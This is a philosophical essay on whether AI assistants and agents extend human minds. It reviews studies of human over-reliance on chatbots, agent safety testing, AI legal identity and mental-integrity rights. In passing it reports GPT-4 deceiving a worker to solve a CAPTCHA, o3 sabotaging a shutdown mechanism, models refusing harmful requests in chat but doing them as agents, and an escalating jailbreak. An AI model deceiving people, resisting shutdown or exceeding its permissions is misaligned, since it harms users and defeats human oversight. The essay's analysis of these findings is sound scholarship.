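A chatbot can serve as both a thinking aid and a companion. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had discussed the plan with Sarai, a Replika companion chatbot, which called the plan wise and told him he was well trained. Doctors later found that he was suffering from psychosis. Osler argues that his delusion was distributed across him and the chatbot. Sarai helped him develop his plans, as a journal might, but it also acted as a *quasi-Other*, something he experienced as another person who agreed with him. This second role is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chatbot was part of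 his mind, because agreement is reassuring when it seems to come from someone else. If Otto's notebook repeated his opinion of a museum, he wouldn't feel that it had confirmed that opinion.

Having its own goals doesn't automatically exclude a system from holding a user's beliefs, since Clark and Chalmers allowed that a waiter could hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. But if the restaurant tells the waiter to sell more fish, his recommendations depend partly on what the restaurant wants, and asking him no longer gives the customer direct access to their own tastes. Separate goals therefore weaken the case for standing beliefs, because the user's access to the information depends on what the other party wants.

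Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would say that a generative model has no goals in the full sense. Its output is *purpose-structured* because the model was trained on what people wrote for their own purposes, but the model isn't an autonomous agent with purposes. Noller (2025) similarly treats language models as parts of extended human agency, not as autonomous moral subjects. A model could also be neither. Ruth's agent, for example, may not be a moral subject but may still carry out a company's instructions that conflict with what she wants.

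We can test how far the agent follows Ruth by seeing what changes its decisions. If she says she wants her evenings free and it starts declining dinners, those decisions depend on her aims. If it starts accepting invitations from the company's business partners after the company changes its instructions, those decisions depend on the company's aims. An agent that responded only to Ruth's aims could fairly be counted as part of how she runs the charity, but one that often served the company's would be more like someone else's employee.

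Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that we should model AI as part of the self rather than as a separate agent. They also warn against handing over judgment without clear limits, so they aren't recommending what Ruth has done. They want people to keep responsibility for goals and values while AI handles large-scale pattern-finding and inference, with each constraining the other. That advice is reasonable, but it makes most sense if the person and the AI are separate.

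### The person as the candidate part

Ruth's agent has to ask her before it makes a payment. It asks several times a day, and she approves every request within seconds. By the conditions applied to Otto's notebook, Ruth is a better candidate for part of the agent than the agent is for part of her. The agent never pays without consulting her, gets an answer easily, and acts on it without checking.

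*Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* (2017) described *human-extended machine cognition*, in which people supply abilities that a machine lacks. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives the example of GPT-4 hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA and telling them that it was visually impaired. The person's reading of the CAPTCHA was arguably part of GPT-4's process for getting past it, though a single job is too little to make someone a lasting part of an agent.

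Schneider's own claim is much larger. In the *Global Brain Argument*, she argues that AI systems will become far more capable than people in at least some respects, and that one or more of them will spread through the internet's main services to form a system that adapts and organises itself. People will then become *nodes* in it. A camera filming a beach is a one-way node because it only sends information, while people are two-way nodes because they also receive information and change in response. Schneider thinks social media already works like this. A platform shows users upsetting material to hold their attention, records how they react, and adjusts what it shows them next. She isn't sure that a global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years unless something unforeseen happens.

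Schneider doubts that using a laptop extends anyone's cognition, and thinks brain implants are much better candidates. A person could therefore be a node in the network without having a mind that extends into it.

But Schneider's sense of "node" is very broad, covering anything that supplies sensory input or computes a function for the system. By a similar standard, everyone who buys bread is a node in the economy, which responds to them and changes what they do. Nora would also fail a stricter test, which requires that changing a part make a detectable difference to the performance of the whole. If she closed her accounts, her own feed would stop, but the network would work just as before. Ruth's place in her agent is easier to defend, because the payments stop when she stops.

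Schneider adds that people may not know what kind of system they belong to. Several networks can use the same app, some of them may be secret, and even specialists may be unable to find where one network ends. The subject is therefore hard to identify, and asking people which systems they belong to is no more reliable than asking a model what "I" refers to. People may still be parts of these systems, since a brain cell is part of a brain without having any information about whose brain it is.

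## Measuring how people consult and believe AI systems

Leo, who asks his assistant before doing almost anything, is invented, and we can only learn how many real users resemble him by measuring. In the main experiments of 2025 and 2026 on AI advice, researchers measured how often people consult an AI that could help them, how often they accept wrong answers from it, and how well they do after losing it, though they weren't testing the conditions set for Otto's notebook.

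### How often people ask

The reliability condition concerns how often someone consults the aid as a share of the occasions when it is relevant, and surveys of use don't measure that share. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 43% of 121 participants said they used chatbots several times a day, and 45% said they asked one for advice on personal decisions at least a few times a week. Someone who makes fifty such decisions a week and asks a chatbot about three of them belongs to the 45%, but makes the other 47 without consulting it.

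An experimenter can fix the number of chances people have to consult an AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 238 people could use a chatbot on each question, and they used it on a little over half of the questions.

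In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that people consulted the AI far more often than in Shaw and Nave's study. The six questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. In the two experiments that counted requests, participants consulted the AI on 88% and 91% of the questions when nothing was at stake, and on 76% and 82% when they gained or lost ten cents per answer. The rates may be higher than Shaw and Nave's because people can tell that they don't know the turtle's colour, whereas the answer "ten cents" in Shaw and Nave's study feels like knowledge.

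Averages hide how much people differ in how often they consult AI. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people making forecasts had to enter a code before they could see an AI's recommendation. They tried to see it in 53.6% of cases with a four-character code and 42.4% with a ten-character code. Many attempts failed, so in the two versions with the longer code they saw the advice 29.7% and 19.6% of the time. Of the 69 participants, 20 never saw it in the ten rounds that required a code, and three saw it every time. So a few keystrokes can make an aid fail the accessibility condition, and therefore the reliability condition, for most people but not for everyone.

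Otto's notebook was a constant in his life, while these participants used an unfamiliar assistant for one session. Even a 91% consultation rate on six questions about films is weak evidence of what they do during the rest of the week. It might support the claim that the AI was part of how they worked out their answers, but it hardly supports the claim that the AI held their standing beliefs.

### Following wrong answers

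A chatbot's correct answers are a poor test of users' trust, because users might have given the same answers anyway. Shaw and Nave therefore used hidden instructions to make their GPT-4o chatbot answer some questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others. When people consulted it, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones.

The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the planted errors were ones that people tend to make on their own. A separate group of 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it wasn't. These scores include questions on which they never opened the chatbot. When they did read a wrong answer, they rejected it 20.2% of the time, so at most 20.2% of their final answers to those questions could be right. If they would otherwise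 have done as well as the group without a chatbot, it still turned about a quarter of those answers from right to wrong. They were also more confident than the other group, at 77% against 65%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which someone hands over a limited task, such as a sum to a calculator, and stays in charge of the reasoning. The experiment recorded people's answers but not how hard they thought, so it can't distinguish someone who surrendered from someone who carefully read the short explanation given with each chatbot answer and found it convincing. The trust condition requires automatic endorsement, so 79.8% is better read as an upper limit on how often these users met the condition when the chatbot was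 wrong.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they read, compared with 20.0% for the others. Because they had both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which made the difference. Either way, the result makes it hard to give a fixed verdict on whether a person and a chatbot count as one agent, since these users, like Record and Miller's driver, came closer to meeting the trust condition when little depended on the answer.

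Marcoccia and colleagues looked at whether people admit when they don't know an answer. They asked about film details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, and told participants they could decline to answer. Without the AI, people declined 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in its replication. With the AI available, they declined 6% and 3%. In a later experiment, the AI's advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

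Participants with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. In the last three experiments, when no money was at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it, so the AI must have led people to get some questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right. Confidence, which one experiment measured, rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with the AI.

Clark and Chalmers counted an owner's "I don't know" against the Filofax, so the near disappearance of that answer seems to favour extension. But the participants had usually read the AI's answer before replying, so they may have had no belief about the matter until they asked the AI, like Nora with her bridge.

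A follow rate of 79.8% is open to several interpretations. A defender of the extended mind can say that many people already treat chatbots as Otto treats his notebook, while a critic can say that these people were gullible, or that they reasonably believed a kind of source that is usually right. Shaw and Nave treat AI as "System 3", a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation, that works outside the brain. A defender of the embedded view could accept all their data and call System 3 a source of advice. Experiments like these can establish whether a user meets the trust condition, but not whether meeting it makes the AI part of a mind, because that dispute is about coupling and constitution.

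### Trust after a run of errors

Otto has had years to find out whether his notebook is reliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how quickly people learn this about an AI. In the first of four experiments, 123 students discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

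In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of students when it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% when it had been right in half of them, and 61% when it had been wrong in all four. Students had felt unsure about this last question, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. Four errors in a row therefore reduced trust but did not remove it. Students who had seen the AI make all four errors rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 afterwards, so anyone relying on those ratings would have underestimated how often they accepted its answers.

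Without feedback, people didn't learn which AI to trust. In Jones and colleagues' main results, a consistently right AI persuaded people 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% when people got feedback. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because two of the later experiments ended with a question people felt sure about. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing, so Carter and Kallestrup's extra requirement, that people have independent grounds for endorsing a resource, would exclude a good deal of ordinary chatbot use.

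Persuasion is also problematic as evidence for the trust condition. The students exchanged about six messages per conversation with an AI arguing for a position. Someone who gives in after an argument hasn't endorsed the answer automatically, and the exchange looks more like testimony than remembering.

People may also accept an AI's view on physics without letting it influence what they do with their money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed their decisions, so their liking the advice did not show that they would act on it.

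The experiment closest to the case of Otto's altered notebook didn't involve AI. *AI may blunt our thinking skills* (Frankel, 2025) describes a 2019 study at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. The researchers secretly added a word to the list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. This is better evidence of automatic endorsement than the chatbot experiments, because people had no reason to treat their own list as advice. Leo's assistant writes his notes for him, so he would probably be even less likely to notice a planted entry.

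### Taking the AI away

Leo would be expected to do worse on the day his assistant stops working whether it was part of his mind, an aid or a second agent, so doing worse that day is no evidence that it was part of his mind. Comparing his performance without the assistant to his performance before he had it is more informative. If he now remembers less than he did then, he has changed, possibly because he adapted to having the assistant. A comparison with people who never had an assistant is less clear, since they may have improved through practice that he missed.

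*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. A control group did all 15 problems without AI. The second trial added a test beforehand, and the third used reading comprehension instead of fractions. The table shows how people did on the last three questions, when nobody had AI.

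| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, controls | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could reach three by copying answers. The second trial fixed this by using the pretest to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

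Liu and colleagues also compared participants' final test results with their pretest results. In the AI group, 61% said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and their solve rate fell by 11 points from pretest to final test. The rate rose by five points among those who had asked for hints, and by one point among the controls. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because the controls faced the same ones. But participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may already have been less willing to work.

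People don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel more effortful, which fits the increase in skipped problems. If so, these people adapted to an assistant they had only just started using by trying less hard. Falling below one's earlier level is therefore a sign of adaptation to an aid, but it can happen long before the aid is as much a part of someone's life as Otto's notebook is of his.

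The best-known evidence from longer use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors at four Polish centres who regularly used such a system performed without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months after.

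The colonoscopy study compares unaided work after exposure to AI with unaided work before it, which is close to the comparison we want. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had AI, they decided at random which colonoscopies would use it, so doctors weren't keeping the difficult patients for one method. But the before-and-after comparison wasn't randomized, and the review points out that the season or the mix of patients could have changed too. The plausible range for the drop is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń's team was surprised that the drop was larger at centres with higher starting rates, and took it to mean that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The larger drop could also be partly chance, since a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

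Trials with students more often show missed learning than lost ability. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A version designed to tutor them partly avoided this harm. Because such a trial compares one group of pupils with another, those who had the AI may have learned less without losing any ability they already had. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and what they learned from them. It argues that calculators and search engines had no such effect because they left the reasoning to the student.

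In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a game scored in discs, first with AI help and then without it. Among 97 players, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Only players who had thought aloud to the AI on at least 40% of their turns later outscored people who had never had its help, by 1.78 discs per game. They may have been more reflective players from the start. If the AI did help them, this would count as teaching rather than extension on Hernández-Orallo and Vold's account, because an extender's benefit disappears entirely when it is removed.

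### Dependent and autonomous offloading

These differences between users suggest that it matters how people hand over work, as well as how much. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *dependent* from *autonomous offloading*. In dependent offloading, people let the AI do the central thinking and accept its output with little evaluation. In autonomous offloading, they use its output to stimulate or check their own ideas and decide what to keep.

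Zhu and colleagues surveyed 589 students and early-career workers in three waves. People who reported more dependent offloading also reported handing over more decisions about what mattered and what to conclude, and they were less interested in the work for its own sake. Both were linked to lower ratings of their own creativity, judgment and ability to work alone. People who reported more autonomous offloading were more interested in the work and rated themselves higher. The two kinds of offloading were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08), so the same person can do a lot of both. They also had similar immediate benefits, which would make it hard for users to notice that their offloading had become dependent.

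All of this evidence is self-reported, and it can't show that dependent offloading causes the poorer ratings. People who doubt their own ability may rely on AI more. In *When Thinking Is Outsourced*, Si, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 353 Chinese students and also found that those who used AI in more sophisticated ways tended to report more dependence on it, so skill with AI may not protect people from relying on it too much.

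Zhu and colleagues separate trust from control over one's thinking. Someone can trust an AI and still decide which questions to ask and what to conclude, or can distrust it and defer to it anyway to avoid the effort. Dependent offloading can therefore occur without trust, although it seems to fit the trust condition better than autonomous offloading, which seems to fit the idea of thinking with a tool. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), based on software engineering students' accounts of their work, gives examples of people deferring to an AI they distrust. Some students stopped evaluating the code that AI produced and relied on it more and more, especially for parts of a project they didn't understand. They were also frustrated by its confident mistakes, and one called it a "gaslighter". Measuring trust only by how often these students used the AI's code would give high scores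 to people who didn't trust it.

### When people offload and what they lose

In *Cognitive offloading and its consequences*, Cooperrider (2026) interviews Sam Gilbert, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London who studies why people offload. Much of his research concerns reminders. In one of his group's tasks, people can earn full points for remembering something themselves or fewer points for using a reminder. They tend to choose reminders more often than would earn them the most points, partly because they underestimate their memories and partly to save effort. In the research that Si and colleagues review, people similarly offload more when a task seems hard, when they doubt their ability, and when a reliable aid is within reach.

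The reliability condition is harder to apply when consultation depends on the user's confidence. Otto consults his notebook because his memory has failed, and that won't change from one day to the next. Most people consult an aid when they feel unsure, so how often they consult it depends on how well they judge their own memory. A user who became more confident might stop asking, even though the assistant and its notes hadn't changed.

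Gilbert and Cooperrider also discuss three possible drawbacks of offloading: people may forget what they expect to find online, forget what they have photographed, and become worse at finding their way after using GPS. Frankel describes a 2018 study in which people who photographed objects in a museum were worse at remembering them afterwards. The psychologist Lauren Richmond tells Frankel that someone who writes a shopping list and leaves it at home is worse off than if they had planned to remember the items.

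The shopper remembers fewer items than if they had never had a list, but they are no worse at memorising. They didn't memorise these items because they expected to have the list. The Polish doctors may instead have lost skill at spotting growths on the screen. If Leo lost his assistant, he would be missing the addresses he had never learned, and he might also have become worse at learning new ones. A psychologist could separate these two losses by giving him new addresses to learn without the assistant and comparing his score with one from three years earlier, before he had it.

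## What a verdict changes in safety testing, liability and privacy

If the company behind Leo's assistant deletes his notes, he could complain about lost data or, if the notes were part of his mind, about the more serious matter of interference with it. Engineers who test agents and courts that handle harm agents cause also have to decide what counts as one system, and the criteria for Otto's notebook may not suit their purposes.

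### A questionnaire for the model

A common way to test a model's safety is to describe a situation and ask what it would do. In the TrustLLM benchmark, for example, the model reads that it is babysitting and chooses between keeping the child safe and exposing it to something potentially lethal. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that such answers tell us little about how an agent built on the same model will behave.

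They compare this with personality tests. A questionnaire about extraversion is useful only if people who score highly on it also behave like extraverts, a property psychologists call *construct validity*. A safety questionnaire would have this property only if the model's answers matched what it does in real situations, whatever scaffold it runs in. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the scaffold, which they think changes four things.

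The first difference is the input. In their invented example, a model reads in a questionnaire that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and must answer whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office chat and a cheerful email mentioning that the company will switch to a new version tomorrow. It would have to work out that the switch meant its own retirement. As evidence that such differences matter, they cite studies in which models changed their answers when researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning.

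Outputs differ too, because an agent can combine many commands that each look harmless, while a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed options. In one cited study, a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions correctly, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools.

The third difference is continual interaction. A model usually gives one answer to a questionnaire, but an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. Long exchanges also give attackers more chances. One *jailbreak* (a method of getting a model to break its rules) that gradually escalates its requests worked on GPT-4 56% of the time.

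A scaffold changes the model's internal processing by prompting it to plan and supplying it with memories. One simple scaffold raised a model's success rate at the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%.

Several of these results are about what systems can do, whereas the questionnaires are supposed to measure what they tend to do. A scaffold that helps a model solve more puzzles doesn't necessarily make it less honest. The jailbreak result shows that a long conversation differs from a single question, but this is also true of ordinary chatbots.

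Direct comparisons of chat and agent behavior are better evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whom Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite, found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when running as agents, even without a jailbreak. After MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a misaligned model on human preferences, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. So safety training may fail to carry over from chat to agent tasks for much the same reasons as test results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say nobody yet knows how large the gap generally is.

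The extended mind criteria would exclude some of the components that matter most in safety testing. A tool that sends email isn't part of an agent's thinking by the parity test, but a safety test has to include it. A tool the agent uses once a year fails the reliability condition, yet that one use might delete a database. A tester needs to know whether a component changes what the agent does, which is closer to the first half of Kaplan's test.

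### Retesting after a change

How much an engineer has to retest depends on what the change could affect. Moving the same notes to another server should matter little, unless the new server is so slow that the scaffold starts skipping lookups. A new search method may return different notes, so the engineer should repeat the tests in which the agent used its store. If an agent that could only read email can now send it, its earlier refusals are weak evidence of how it will behave now, because it can do things it could previously only talk about. Repeating a random sample of the other tests would also be sensible, since even a tool the agent never uses adds a description to the model's input.

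A store also changes even when nobody replaces it. After six months, it may hold thousands of entries that didn't exist when the engineer tested the agent, perhaps including some that an attacker planted. Testing the agent only with an empty store would miss their effects.

No one can test every combination of components, because ten optional ones already give 1,024 possible agents, and outside developers can put a model into scaffolds its maker has never seen. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend testing agents in realistic situations and checking that the tests catch models known to misbehave, such as ones researchers trained to do so. They still see a use for questionnaires about narrow risks in chat, where the bare model is closer to what people use.

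### Which AI did it

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and works with several small Qwen models that examine nearby networks. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the Qwen models are gone, and nobody will claim the copy of Claude that approved the route.

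Arbel and colleagues say the law needs two kinds of identity for AI. *Thin identity* connects each action by an AI to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the units themselves. They think thin identity isn't enough because owners can't foresee or supervise everything their agents do. If a Wal-Mart employee committed a murder and the law could punish only Wal-Mart, the law would do little to deter the employee, the one person who could easily have prevented the murder. They argue that an AI pursuing a goal can be deterred too, whether or not it is conscious, because it will avoid actions that deprive it of the resources it needs.

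To deter harm, punishment has to fall on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a public that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one deters neither, and the law has to treat them as a single agent.

This criterion is about shared goals, and it can give different results from coupling. Two copies of a model that never exchange information don't form a coupled system, but if either copy's success would satisfy the goals of both, they are one agent for the purpose of deterrence. A notes file may be part of an agent's memory, but it has no goals of its own that a penalty could frustrate.

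The same question affects safety tests. Arbel and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the prompt told it to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when told they were the only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but it might be another case of models reacting to small changes in wording. If Arbel and colleagues are right, a promise to preserve a model's weights will reassure it only if its goals belong to the weights and not to one conversation.

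Because an AI's goals are hard to observe, Arbel and colleagues propose a legal unit called the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. One AI would hold a cryptographic key and could give others limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. Anything an AI did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act. The A-corp would therefore be responsible for any resulting harm, and a court wouldn't have to decide whether 17 copies of Claude were one agent or 17. A public register would identify the A-corp's owners.

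Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop because an AI in charge of an A-corp's money would share full control only with AIs that had the same goals, and A-corps that chose badly would go bankrupt. This is plausible for AIs that make long-term plans, but less so for an agent whose job lasts only a few hours.

Arbel and colleagues' proposal also seems to fit payments and contracts better than it fits their own example. A router that accepts a default password doesn't require an A-corp's key, so the copy of Claude that used the contractor's network might leave no signed record. They would eventually make registration compulsory and require businesses to check credentials, but that would do little when the router itself doesn't check them.

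### Ruth approves a payment

Suppose Ruth's charity owes a local shelter $20,000. A stranger emails false bank details for the shelter, and her AI agent saves them. When the agent asks her to approve the payment, she does so within seconds, as usual, and the money goes to the stranger. The agent couldn't pay without Ruth's approval, and she would never have chosen that account without the agent. Ruth and the agent arguably made the payment as one system.

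This doesn't settle whom the shelter can sue. If the charity owned an A-corp that ran the agent, the shelter could sue the A-corp for the loss. But Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have put in. If the A-corp had $5,000, the shelter could get at most $5,000 from it. A court might make the charity pay more if the charity had severely underfunded the A-corp for the work it did, and Ruth might be personally liable if her approval was negligent.

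To divide the loss, the court would have to consider what each party in the joint system could have prevented. Ruth could have phoned the shelter, and the agent's developer could have made it flag new bank details. The trust condition would be a poor guide, because Ruth's habit of approving without reading brings her and the agent closer to being one system. If that excused her, the least careful users would have the best defence. Making her liable for everything the agent did would also be unfair, because she would pay for mistakes she had no chance to catch.

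### Tearing a page out of Otto's notebook

The extended mind criteria seem more relevant to rights that protect the mind. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2024) discuss a moral right against nonconsensual interference with one's mind. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees respect for "mental integrity" but doesn't define it. Tesink and colleagues argue that this right would cover much more if minds extended, but they don't argue that minds do extend.

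Suppose Otto says he wants to visit the museum, and someone tears the page with its address out of his notebook. If the page is part of the physical basis of his belief, this is like chemically altering the brain circuits Inga uses to remember. Anyone who thinks altering Inga's brain would infringe her right to mental integrity should then say the same about tearing out Otto's page.

Tesink and colleagues also discuss the real case of Patient R, whose brain implant warned her of epileptic seizures. After several years its manufacturer, which was short of money, made her have it removed, and she suffered lasting emotional harm. If minds are confined to brains, the removal may have infringed her right because of the distress it caused. If the implant had become part of her mind, the removal was itself an infringement, however she felt afterwards. Tesink and colleagues accept that prison could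 then infringe the right too, since it separates people from their phones.

In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Carter and Palermos argue that damaging a device can be assault if the device is part of a person. They define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for that person's mental or other faculties, so if a device can be such a part, deliberately compromising it plausibly counts. The law treats assault as more serious than damage to property, as *Extended Implicit Bias* explains. A writer at Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) knew that a computer virus was legally an offence against property, but it felt like a personal attack.

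Carter and Palermos use Palermos's feedback criterion, which excludes friends' phone numbers stored on a SIM card but can include a laptop that someone is using to work through a problem. By this standard, tearing the page out of Otto's notebook, which is the main example for Tesink and colleagues, may not be assault.

### Deleting Leo's notes

Now suppose Leo's company deletes three years of notes to save on storage. If the notes had become part of his memory, Tesink and colleagues' reasoning implies that the company infringed his right to mental integrity. On Carter and Palermos's account, notes that Leo never sees may be too much like the SIM card to count, though his daily conversations with the assistant might. The deletion would also be hard to call assault if the company meant only to cut costs.

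Altering the notes could be worse than deleting them. If Leo asks for his dentist's address and the assistant has nothing, he knows something is missing. But if the company adds restaurants that pay it to his list of favourites, he may go on acting on preferences he never had.

Leo's position is also weaker than Otto's because Otto owns his notebook, while Leo probably owns neither the server nor the model, and the company's terms may allow it to delete what he relies on. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes Chalmers as saying that if the extended mind hypothesis is right, stealing his phone is "more akin to assault" than theft. On that view, the company would own the equipment that held part of Leo's mind.

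The law could protect users' interests in an assistant's memory without treating that memory as part of the user. It could require companies to give notice before deleting the memory, let users take a copy elsewhere, and ban secret changes. European data protection law already gives people rights to a copy of their personal data and to have errors corrected. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, without deciding that a phone is part of a person.

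In *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, Capriati (2026) objects to treating stored data as thoughts. In the book under review, Palermos argues that outsiders with access to people's extended minds could inspect their contents in detail. Capriati replies that most people would find mind-reading far worse than having someone read their phone. Capriati suggests that we value thoughts partly because they can't be put exactly into words, whereas stored data has already been translated into text or images. Usefulness doesn't explain the difference, because a walker caught on a mountain at night might rather lose their own memory of the way down than the route on their phone.

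This may explain why mind-reading is so disturbing, but it doesn't show that reading Leo's notes is a minor intrusion. If the notes record what his doctor told him, reading them reveals much the same thing as reading his mind would. Medical records are confidential although nobody thinks they are part of a patient's mind, so ordinary privacy law can protect such facts. It would need to cover alteration as well as disclosure, because a company could change Leo's preferences without revealing anything to anyone.

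### Different boundaries for the same system

Douglas (2024), in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, would accept that tearing a page from someone's diary can infringe this right if minds extend. For readers who find that implausible, he suggests protecting only the parts of the mind that aren't extended. He points out that the extended mind thesis is about where the mind ends, and moral protection can cover less than the whole mind.

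But we would need a reason other than location for the narrower boundary, or the parity argument would apply to rights as it did to beliefs. One possible reason is that a company can restore Leo's notes from a backup, while nobody can do that for Inga's memory, though this doesn't hold if the company keeps no backup. Another is that interfering with Inga's brain also interferes with her body.

Douglas's distinction also applies outside ethics, where different questions about the same thing can have different answers without conflict. The email tool on Ruth's agent belongs inside the boundary for a safety test, though it isn't part of anyone's mind. A distant copy of the agent with the same goals might belong inside the boundary for deterrence but have no effect on the test. Leo's notes could be part of his memory and also data that he has a legal right to copy.

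There may still be a correct boundary of the mind. Many countries legally treat people as adults at 18, but researchers can still ask when the brain finishes maturing. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether Leo believed that his dentist was on 53rd Street before he asked, whatever the law says about deleting the note.

Some philosophers use ethical and legal judgments to assess the extended view itself. Ruiz Rivera, in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, examines whether the view gains an advantage by better fitting our ethical and legal judgments about objects. Capriati thinks its legal consequences count against it. Both have to allow for the fact that people's judgments about phones partly reflect how easily a phone can be replaced, which has little to do with whether it is part of a mind.

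Finding a single boundary matters less in practice for an agent like Codex. An engineer can find out how a note affects its behaviour, and a court can decide who pays for its mistakes, without knowing whether Codex has a mind. For Leo, the boundary could still matter if the law protected minds more strongly than data, because a judge would then have to decide whether the company had deleted a mind or data.
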